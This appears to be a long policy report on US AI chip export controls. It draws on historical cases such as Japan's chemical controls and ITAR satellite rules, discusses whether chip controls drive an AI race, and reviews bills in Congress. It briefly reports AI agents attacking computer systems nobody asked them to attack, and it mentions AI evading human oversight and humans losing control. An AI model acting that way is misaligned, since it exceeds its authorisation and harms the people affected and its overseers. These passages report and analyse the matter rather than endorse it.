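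Data-centre companies can hedge mainly through their contracts. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore quoted by AsiaOne, expects operators to ask customers who will use the computing power and to require them to report any change in ownership or use. This would produce much of the information a safety regulator might want, though each company would hold its own records. Operators can also seek fewer Chinese customers, or American partners whose purchases are exempt. Either step would leave Chinese developers with less computing power to rent, even where BIS was willing to license it.

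Customers have to consider that Washington may cut off AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July, less than three weeks later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). By then the department had not enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights for more than a year, so a company that had studied the published rules would have had little warning.

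A foreign business that depends on an American model can protect itself by keeping a second model ready. The safest choice is one with published weights, because the business can run it on its own machines and no government can withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded. Patel and colleagues note that many American start-ups already rely on Chinese models of this kind. Businesses elsewhere have at least as much reason to do so, and each interruption in access makes the precaution look more worthwhile.

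## Controls later relaxed: Japanese chemicals and American satellites

When the United States loosened its chip export rules, China limited imports of the chips, so it is unclear whether Chinese companies would have gone back to Nvidia. Two older cases offer more evidence of what buyers do after a control ends. Japan tightened its licensing of three chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019 and restored the old terms in 2023. The United States controlled exports of commercial satellites under its weapons rules from 1999 to 2014, and some European manufacturers began advertising satellites with no American parts.

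### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the new licensing on 1 July 2019, three days before it took effect. The three chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which lithography machines print circuit patterns; and fluorinated polyimide, which protects display panels.

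METI said that export controls depend on "international relations of trust", according to BSS's *Japan restricts chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019). It also claimed to have found "inappropriate cases" in Korea's handling of the goods. But the two governments were already arguing over a 2018 ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court, which ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Resumed Semiconductor Material Exports, but Korea's Market Share Recovery Remains Difficult* reports that Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, later wrote in his memoir that this dispute had led to the restrictions. Seoul therefore had trouble telling whether the restrictions were a security rule or a bargaining tool, as Beijing later did with the H20.

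The measure required Japanese companies to get a separate licence for each contract, instead of exporting under bulk licences that lasted up to three years. It was not an embargo, and in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), CISTEC expected METI to approve harmless sales fairly quickly. But Morita Chemical, which sent more than 90% of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea, could not export any there for the first six months, and its annual profit fell by 90%.

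The controls affected the three chemicals very differently. Rules against chemical weapons cover most of the pure grades of hydrogen fluoride that chipmakers need, according to CISTEC, a Japanese information centre on export controls. The photoresist controls covered only advanced types, such as those for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. These made up less than 1% of the photoresist trade category by quantity, according to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024).

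Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of each chemical to South Korea with its exports to other countries and its exports of similar products. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. To check that this fall was not due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times for products and countries that the controls did not affect. They found no clear fall in exports of the other two chemicals. Korean buyers had rushed to import photoresist in July 2019, and in December METI again allowed three-year licences for some photoresist sales.

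The South Korean government's response was much larger than the restrictions might seem to justify. In August 2019 it named 100 strategic products and planned to invest 7.8 trillion won over seven years to make them at home. A year later it extended the list to 338. Four major Korean chemical producers roughly tripled their investment between 2019 and 2020.

Little of this effort seems to have gone into invention. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that listed Korean companies able to make the controlled materials expanded production capacity but did not spend more on research. The subsidies were associated with higher profits, but the paper found no evidence that they encouraged research. Some Korean producers must already have been close to making what Samsung needed.

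### What came back after 2023

METI restored the bulk licences in March 2023. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) cites improvements in South Korea's export controls and notes that Seoul would withdraw its World Trade Organization complaint. That month, the South Korean government also announced a plan to compensate the forced labourers through a third party. Japan may therefore have gained something from its leverage, though only after almost four years and a change of president in Seoul.

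The table gives Japan's share of South Korea's imports of each chemical. The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from The Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. The other hydrogen fluoride figures come from a later article in the same newspaper, and the other photoresist figures come from SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025).

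| Chemical | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | After the controls ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Over 40% | 32.2% | 7.7% | Above 20% (2023) |
| Photoresist | 93.2% | 88.3% | 77.4% | 65.4% (2024) |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Not reported | 42.9% | 33.3% | Not reported |

Japanese hydrogen fluoride recovered roughly a third of the share it had lost, while photoresist kept losing share after the controls ended. The polyimide figures are the least reliable. Other Korean trade data put Japan's share at about 90% even after 2020, probably because the categories cover different products, including many that Japan never controlled.

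These are shares of imports, so they exclude what South Korea makes itself. In 2022 the country bought $8.3 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan, 87.6% less than in 2018. If Korean production has replaced some imports, Japan's share of what Korean chipmakers use must be lower than its share of imports in the table.

### Why hydrogen fluoride and photoresist differed

Korean chipmakers had known for years that they depended too heavily on Japan. Mizuho Bank's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023) traces this awareness at least to the 2011 earthquake, which disrupted Japanese supplies. The chipmakers kept buying from Japan because testing another company's chemical meant stopping a production line that was working well, which wasn't worth the trouble until Japan restricted exports.

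By January 2020 the Korean company Soulbrain could mass-produce liquid hydrogen fluoride at 99.9999999999% purity (twelve nines), about as pure as the best Japanese product. Once Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in production, switching back to Japanese suppliers would have meant paying for new tests. For this reason, Mizuho Bank predicted in March 2023 that Japanese exports would not recover. Exports did better than the bank expected in the first year, but Japan's share remained far below its old level.

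The possible savings were also small. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, estimated that South Korea had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost 100. On the roughly $67 million of hydrogen fluoride that South Korea imported from Japan in 2018, that would be $7 million to $13 million a year for the whole country. A company like Samsung would be unlikely to disrupt a working factory for a share of that. Some of the recovery may involve the dry form of hydrogen fluoride, which the most advanced chips need and which Japanese companies still dominate, according to SemiMedia.

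Korean chipmakers mostly kept the same suppliers of advanced photoresist but bought it from a different place. Three Japanese companies hold 97% of the market for the EUV type. Samsung turned to a factory in Belgium that was partly owned by one of them, JSR, and was not covered by the Japanese restrictions. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that Belgium was now sending the expensive EUV type.

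Another of the three, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), began making EUV photoresist in South Korea in 2021. *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the company completed another plant there in September 2026, at a cost of 101 billion won (about $73 million). The falling Japanese share of imports overstates how independent South Korea has become, because JSR's photoresist counts as Belgian in the trade figures and what TOK makes in South Korea is not an import. Korean producers have made real progress with older types of photoresist, but photoresist imports from Japan still grew from $328 million in 2020 to $367 million in 2021, according to the Asia Business Daily.

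Substitution that continued after March 2023, when the restrictions were no longer in force, may reflect fear that Japan will act again, or just the completion of projects already under way. South Korea's government kept a goal of raising the domestically produced share of materials and parts from 30% in 2022 to 50% by 2030, so it did not regard the risk as over. TOK also had an ordinary reason to build near Samsung, which is one of the world's largest chipmakers.

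A country that makes a chemical itself can still depend on other countries for the raw materials. Hydrogen fluoride is made from a mineral called fluorite, and South Korea got 47.5% of its fluorite from China in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Korean chipmakers' reliance on Chinese raw materials deepens* (2024).

Japan's security restrictions may also have pushed some chip production towards China. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China jumped just as the restrictions began. They suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving work to their Chinese plants, where they could count on getting the chemicals. China's own drive to build factories is another possible reason, but it began years earlier and does not explain the sudden jump.

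### Satellites without American parts

Until 1996 the State Department controlled most commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules for exporting weapons. The government then moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules for civilian goods with military uses. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral failed, and Loral joined the investigation into the cause. The US government later fined Loral and another company, Hughes, over claims that they had helped China improve its rockets.

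Congress responded in 1998 by returning satellites to the weapons rules and taking away the president's power to move them out again. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) describes what followed. The rules also covered American components and effectively kept them out of China, so a European satellite containing them could not fly on a cheap Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite. The first one flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, and the operator Eutelsat launched another in October 2011, according to Connectivity Business News.

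American manufacturers blamed the rules for heavy losses. A 2007 government survey found that the US share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The industry put the starting share at 80%, according to Time's *China's Takeoff in the Space Industry*. Companies in the survey blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was 17% of the American space industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue. The Space Review estimated that satellite makers had lost $2.5 billion to $6.0 billion since 1999, and that Alcatel's market share had doubled to over 20% by 2004.

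Hoffner argues that ITAR caused less of the decline than these figures suggest. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered while the weapons rules applied, so those years are a poor example of a market without those rules. The American share also fell just as the dot-com crash was bankrupting satellite operators. By 2013, with ITAR still in force, the share had risen to 69%.

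Launch dates also weaken the story about Alcatel. If its share doubled by 2004, the first ITAR-free satellite, launched in 2005, cannot have contributed to that growth unless the estimate counted orders. But the later recovery in the American share does not prove the rules were harmless, because the share might have been even higher without them. In a second survey, covering 2009 to 2012, 223 companies said the rules had encouraged foreign competitors to offer ITAR-free products.

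A State Department investigation found that the Spacebus 4000, the best-known and most profitable model that its maker claimed was ITAR-free, contained American parts for which some suppliers had never obtained export licences. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had abandoned the line by 2013. Almost no ITAR-free satellites were on sale when the United States relaxed its rules in November 2014.

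That relaxation moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department but kept the ban on China. Customers who wanted a Chinese launch still had to avoid American parts, so the main reason for buying an ITAR-free satellite remained. Foreign companies still advertise such products, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, partly because more governments want space industries that no other country can cut off. Yet Thales Alenia Space itself still buys American products. In April 2026, it called the restrictions a risk but "not a showstopper" and said it was spending more than $100 million a year in the United States (Space Intel Report).

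European companies have not kept any market share they gained from the controls. Europe's share of the world market for building satellites and rockets fell from 21% in 2008 to 6% in 2024, according to SatNews (2026). SatNews attributes the decline to SpaceX, whose Starlink network made up 70% of the mass launched in 2024. Cheap American rockets probably affected who won this market far more than the change in export rules did.

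### How far AI chips are comparable

AI chips are much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. Korean producers took about six months to match the purity of Japanese liquid hydrogen fluoride, and South Korea could buy from Taiwan and the United States in the meantime. EUV photoresist is more like an AI chip, since a few companies from one country make nearly all of it and Korean producers have not caught up. But Japanese companies could keep supplying South Korea, a partner country, from Belgium. Nvidia cannot supply China from a factory abroad in the same way, because American rules cover advanced chips wherever they are made. The closest China came to such a route was renting chips in Malaysia, which BIS has now restricted too.

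Satellites are also difficult to build, but several American and European companies already made them, and Alcatel only needed to replace the American components. Even so, replacing all of them seems to have been too hard. The controls were aimed at China, but the companies that tried to avoid American components were in allied countries. The case is therefore most relevant to companies like ASML, which might try to remove American technology from their machines to escape American rules.

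China, the intended target, kept improving its rockets because its government and companies wanted so many launches. In *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant*, de Selding concludes that the controls completely failed to slow that progress but did hold back China's sales of launches to foreign customers. Something similar could happen with AI chips if Huawei sells every chip it can make to Chinese customers while Nvidia keeps most of the market abroad.

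CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* compares today's chip rules to American satellite controls, arguing that Washington underestimated how easily other countries could find substitutes. Hoffner's evidence makes the comparison doubtful, since American manufacturers had recovered their market share before Washington relaxed any of the satellite controls. Hydrogen fluoride would be a better example for CEPA's argument.

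Whether a control produced a working substitute seems to matter more than how long the control lasted. Japan nearly stopped exporting hydrogen fluoride to Korea for a few months, and four years later its share of Korean imports of the chemical was still only about half what it had been. The satellite rules lasted fifteen years, and the leading ITAR-free product disappeared before they ended. A substitute is likely to survive if customers have already built it into their production and it performs about as well as the original. On that basis, Chinese chips should be more likely to stay in use for running finished models than for training new ones.

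Neither case shows how a rival responds when a control ends, because South Korea was a partner and the satellite ban on China never ended. Korean chipmakers were free to return to Japanese suppliers, and did so for some hydrogen fluoride, but Chinese companies would need Beijing's permission to go back to buying American chips.

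## Chip access and the incentive to race

Export controls limit how fast Chinese companies can develop AI. They may also influence how fast American companies choose to develop it and how urgently Beijing treats it. People who worry about AI accidents disagree about whether the controls make developers more careful or less.

### A lead as time to be careful

The safety case for chip controls starts from computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. If the United States withholds both, American developers should be able to take time over safety without a Chinese company overtaking them. Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering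 it.

If neither country had a lead in AI, neither could stop to fix a problem without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". He was worried about a race between equally matched countries.

In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make models more reliably do what people intend. Amodei wants to slow down now because AI increasingly helps build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

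This argument works only if the lead lasts at least as long as the safety work and the companies use it for that work. A lead over China does not protect an American company from its American rivals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

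### Denial as a reason to hurry

Chinese officials know that since 2022 Washington has wanted the largest possible lead in chips. They could reasonably conclude that Washington considers AI decisive and will never willingly let them catch up. If so, they have reason to spend more, tolerate more risk, and distrust any proposal that both sides slow down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

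One possible reaction is military. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that the United States could lose a race, that the race could start a war, and that whoever won could lose control of an AI far more capable than people. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each government may misjudge who is ahead or fear that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. States have sometimes gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining such an advantage, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that two nuclear powers would do so over a technology that still sounds like science fiction to many politicians. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo also thinks Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan.

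The leader may also hurry, to use its advantage while it lasts. That advantage could run out even under a steady policy as Chinese chips improve, but unstable rules add another way to lose it. A developer with a dependable two-year lead could plan a one-year delay, but the delay would be much riskier if Washington might license far better chips to China halfway through it.

### Whether looser rules could calm a rival

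Repeatedly loosening the rules gives China more chips to race with, but it could also weaken China's incentive to race. A government convinced that its survival depended on building superintelligence first would be unlikely to let its rival buy the H200 in return for a 25% charge. Chinese officials might therefore infer that Washington isn't acting as if it were in a race, whatever its politicians say, and that China can take its time.

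This is plausible, but Chinese officials have also seen a lot of evidence against it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation to Congress, from its commission on China, for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Even the loosening of export controls had a competitive motive, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Chinese officials would have found it hard to conclude from this that the United States had a settled and relaxed view of AI, and an unsettled view gives them little reason to slow down.

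### How long the American lead is

Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models run from about three months to a year. Using general benchmark scores, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei says American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead", in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). These figures measure different things, and Raschka's excludes models that companies have not released.

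All three are shorter than the year or two that Amodei would like for safety work. If American developers took that long and Chinese developers did not slow down, the Americans would lose their lead before they finished. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) makes a stronger version of this objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so a lead over China cannot be enough and the two countries will probably have to cooperate.

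The lead in hardware is much larger than the lead in models. Nvidia's output in 2026 has roughly 25 times the computing power of Huawei's. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, put the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs at about tenfold a year. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips and everything else were equal, they would be behind by about

log₁₀ 25 ≈ 1.4 years

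and by more if the growth is slower. This is a crude calculation, because companies also use chips for research and for serving customers, but the result is clearly longer than the gap that anyone observes. The Decoder reports Anthropic's explanation. Chinese companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in this account, but the evidence on smuggling and rentals supports part of it. Clever engineering must also explain some of the difference.

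The same arithmetic gives an idea of how much a change of policy could matter. Chris McGuire expected three million H200s to at least triple the AI computing power that China could add in 2026. Tripling the size of the largest Chinese training runs would be worth

log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.5 years

or about six months, which is most or all of the lead on several of these estimates. Beijing admitted so few H200s that nothing of the kind happened. But an American developer deciding in January 2026 how long it could afford to delay a model had no way of knowing that.

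The executives of Baidu and Tencent discussed the chip shortage in terms of speed and sales. Neither said whether it had made his company more or less careful, and it could do either. A company that cannot yet train its next model has more time to study its current one. But safety tests also need chips, and a company that is short of them may prefer to use them to serve customers.

### Beijing's choices so far

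Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If denying China chips were enough to start such a race, four years of US export controls should have started one. But the controls may have left China unable to race, even if its leaders wanted to.

China's handling of the H200 is better evidence, because in this case it had a choice. Chinese officials left most of the chips in Hong Kong, apparently to protect domestic chipmakers, and so gave up AI progress in 2026 for independence later. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence would have taken every H200 it could get.

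The controls have therefore encouraged China to race in chipmaking more clearly than in AI itself. The two are connected, since a country with its own chips can race in AI later without another country's permission, and Beijing may be preparing for a longer contest. The difference still matters for safety, because rushing to build a chip factory may waste money but doesn't involve skipping tests on a dangerous model.

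An effect on American developers is harder to find. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first broad controls in October 2022, and its success set off intense commercial competition. Any comparison of American companies before and after the controls would mostly reflect that competition.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, a leading American AI company, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported the decision on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, the CEO, said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

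In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he backs three bills on the subject: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A few days later, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he included chip controls among the ways to slow AI worldwide and doubted that a halt agreed among the major powers would last.

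Amodei says that a lead lets a company be more cautious, and Anthropic, which he heads, has been cautious. The timing also fits, because Chinese access to chips was shrinking when he announced the delay. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China earlier that month, and the new limits on rented computing power had taken effect. But Amodei had called for slower development in September, before either event, for reasons that had nothing to do with chips. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that American companies worry less about China because they have made their models harder to distil. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway.

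The delay was also too short to require much of a lead. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

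Longer delays would be a better test of whether a chip lead makes companies willing to wait. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives the group's median estimates of what each would do if developers kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
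|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A five-month delay would use up the whole American lead by Raschka's figure, and most of it by Epoch AI's, unless Chinese developers also waited. A company or government that accepted the delay would need some confidence that China's chip supply would not suddenly grow in the meantime.

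The AI Futures Project would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China. A pause would be a more convincing sign of restraint than selling chips, because it would set the leader back. Chip sales make money for Nvidia and the US Treasury, so Washington might allow them for reasons unrelated to restraint.

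Financial interests also influence the American debate. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have been on opposite sides over China all year. Controls deprive Anthropic's Chinese competitors of chips and Nvidia of customers, so each man recommends the policy that would help his company. Either could still be right, but their stake in the outcome is a reason to seek independent evidence.

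### War games and simulated governments

Researchers have tried to learn about AI races by having people, and more recently AI models, act them out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaling almost 200 hours. Participants played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what patterns they had noticed.

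Some of those patterns are reasons not to rely on a lead. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and players stole model weights or technical secrets in nearly every game. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. When one side seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it. Disruptions to the chip supply, mostly through conflict over Taiwan, slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, though even players who had agreed to slow down often deceived one another.

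The facilitators also thought that American elections disrupted long-term strategy and that China was generally more consistent. This resembles the complaint about chip policy, but players who expect the United States to be erratic will tend to play it that way. The game also began in race-like conditions, so it could not show whether export controls cause a race. The last session took place before Washington reversed any of its AI chip controls.

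Le and colleagues simulated the players with language models. Their benchmark covers 1,233 policy documents, including the chip controls of October 2022, and 679 cases in which people recorded whom a policy affected and how. Each AI agent plays one of 34 kinds of participant, such as a government or a chipmaker, and receives a dated record of that participant's real actions. In one version, the agents exchange messages over several rounds and propose joint action to partners they choose. The agents formed no coalition between the United States and China until the researchers required them to include a rival.

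The agents playing the American and Chinese governments may avoid each other simply because language models learn from text full of rivalry between the two countries. They joined forces once they had to include a rival, but this mainly shows that they follow instructions. Le and colleagues acknowledge that giving an agent only old documents does not remove what it learned in training. They also cite a review of 35 earlier studies with simulated agents, 15 of which offered no support for their results except that they seemed plausible.

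The benchmark compares some predictions with real events. Separate agents talking to one another did no better than a single model trained on the historical record at predicting whom a policy helps or harms. The agents' conversations may help an analyst notice possibilities they had missed, but they are poor evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington changed its chip rules again.

### Whether instability adds to the race

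Unstable rules probably add a little to the pressure to race, mainly by making long delays harder to plan. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington changed what Nvidia could sell to China at least four times. Nobody planning a slowdown of a year or more could have assumed that China's chip supply would stay the same. The instability also makes it harder to offer China chips in return for restraint, which weakens one way of ending a race.

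Competition among American companies is a stronger and more constant pressure to race than the reversals in export controls, since the companies are rarely more than a few months apart and export rules don't affect that gap. The controls themselves also seem to matter more than their instability. Under a permanent ban, China would still have known that the United States meant to stay ahead, and would have had at least as much reason to build its own chips. There is no documented case of a developer in either country shortening its safety tests because a chip rule had changed or seemed about to change.

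Such cases might exist without anyone outside the companies knowing. To find them, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested its models, and compare those times with the dates of rule changes and what the developer expected then. They would also need some record of how Chinese officials interpreted the H20 and H200 decisions. An easier step would be to run the same war game many times, with a steady chip supply in half the sessions and a changing one in the other half. The results would still come only from a game, but they would separate the two causes, which none of the existing evidence does.

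Many data centres abroad will probably not have licences for their large Chinese customers by the February 2027 deadline, so Chinese developers that rent those chips have a reason to finish their biggest training runs before then. If they release a burst of models that spring with less testing than usual, that would be the first direct sign of a chip rule causing haste. But a fixed deadline could have that effect even under a stable policy. The effect of instability would be easier to see if BIS extended the deadline and developers kept rushing because they no longer trusted the new date.

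## Who can make a lasting promise: Congress and the Iran nuclear agreement

If Washington traded chips for restraint, it would have to honor the deal for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot promise that, because it or the next administration can rewrite any of its rules. Congress can make longer commitments, but most of the chip bills before it in December 2026 would only make chips harder to sell. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar imbalance, because Congress had written the penalties into law, while much of the relief depended on the president.

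### Powers that Congress handed over

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Congress has passed four general laws since 1949 on exports with both civilian and military uses, and that each left the detailed and urgent decisions to the executive branch. The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, sets broad aims with little detail on particular products. The chip thresholds, the list of restricted countries and the licensing policy are all regulations, so BIS can change them without a vote in Congress.

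The Act lets BIS skip the usual comment period and exempts it from most of the general law that companies use to challenge regulations in court. If BIS sees a risk of a forbidden use, it can impose a licence requirement on a single company, as it did with Nvidia over the H20 chip. An official can do this by telephone if written notice follows within two working days.

Congress can take these powers back, as it did with satellites in 1998. The recent chip bills would take back some of these powers, though one bill would give BIS more.

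### Bills to limit sales

The GAIN AI Act would have made American chipmakers fill outstanding domestic orders before exporting advanced chips to China, and would have barred them from offering better prices abroad. In 2025 the Senate voted 77–20 for an annual defence bill that contained it, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the measure, and negotiators dropped it from the final law.

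The GAIN AI Act's sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says that its main principles survive in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which forbids exports that delay American orders. But BIS can delete that condition at any time. A separate GAIN AI Act now has little purpose, because Banks has put a similar requirement into his next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Under the House version of that bill, BIS would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing an H200 for China, and Congress could block the licence by passing a joint resolution. BIS would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the president could not waive the ban. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David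 Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, opposed it.

Congress has reviewed arms sales in much the same way since the 1970s. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto a resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Khawam argues that Congress's real influence comes earlier. The State Department usually consults the committees in confidence and waits if a senior member objects. That custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the administration ignored an objection and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel. A White House that opposes the chip law might also ignore objections to chip sales.

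The April 2026 Senate text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has no disapproval vote. It relies on the 30-day wait and a list of conditions BIS would have to certify, including that the buyer has not helped China's military and never will, and that the sale does not harm the American lead in installed computing power. The bill classifies chips by memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, so it covers the H20, whose memory is almost three times as fast as the bill's limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second.

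The April text would also stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit under the limits. It would ban any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A new chip with less than a third of the H200's computing power could therefore be illegal to sell to China while the H200 remained eligible for a licence.

Senators put a revised version into the defence bill for 2027. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item the senator reposted, says they shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. If the ban began around the end of 2026, it would end in mid-2028, about six months before the next president takes office. It would be firmer than a BIS rule, but would end too soon for a Chinese chipmaker to infer much about competition over the life of a new factory.

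### Bills on tracking and renting

The Chip Security Act deals with what happens after a sale. It would make the Commerce Department require companies to track the location of advanced chips abroad or monitor their inventories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in the spring of 2026. Policy reversals would weaken such a law less than they weaken a sales limit, because a government needs to know where chips are whether it allows or blocks exports.

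Without waiting for Congress, Nvidia said on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). But a company can change its policy even more easily than a government can change a regulation.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the use of American chips over a network as well as their movement. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. The text in Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) does not require BIS to use this new power. BIS would have to keep Congress informed about planned rules but would not need its approval. A future administration could restrict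 chip rentals one month and allow them the next, so the bill would give BIS more freedom to change course.

BIS went ahead with its own limits on rented computing in November 2026, by controlling the chips that go into a data centre. The bill would still give such limits a clearer legal basis. During the House debate, the Republican Michael Baumgartner said the bill could stop foreign adversaries from remotely training "systems that evade human oversight". People who worry about losing control of AI have a similar concern, though most speakers were concerned about China's military and spying.

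### Prospects in December 2026 and after

The AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts are close to becoming law as part of the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval their supporters needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, along with limits on renting chips from overseas data centres. Faisal reports that the package also includes the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to align their limits on chipmaking tools with American ones. Chinese chipmakers would then find it harder to expand their factories while the ban on Blackwell kept out foreign competition.

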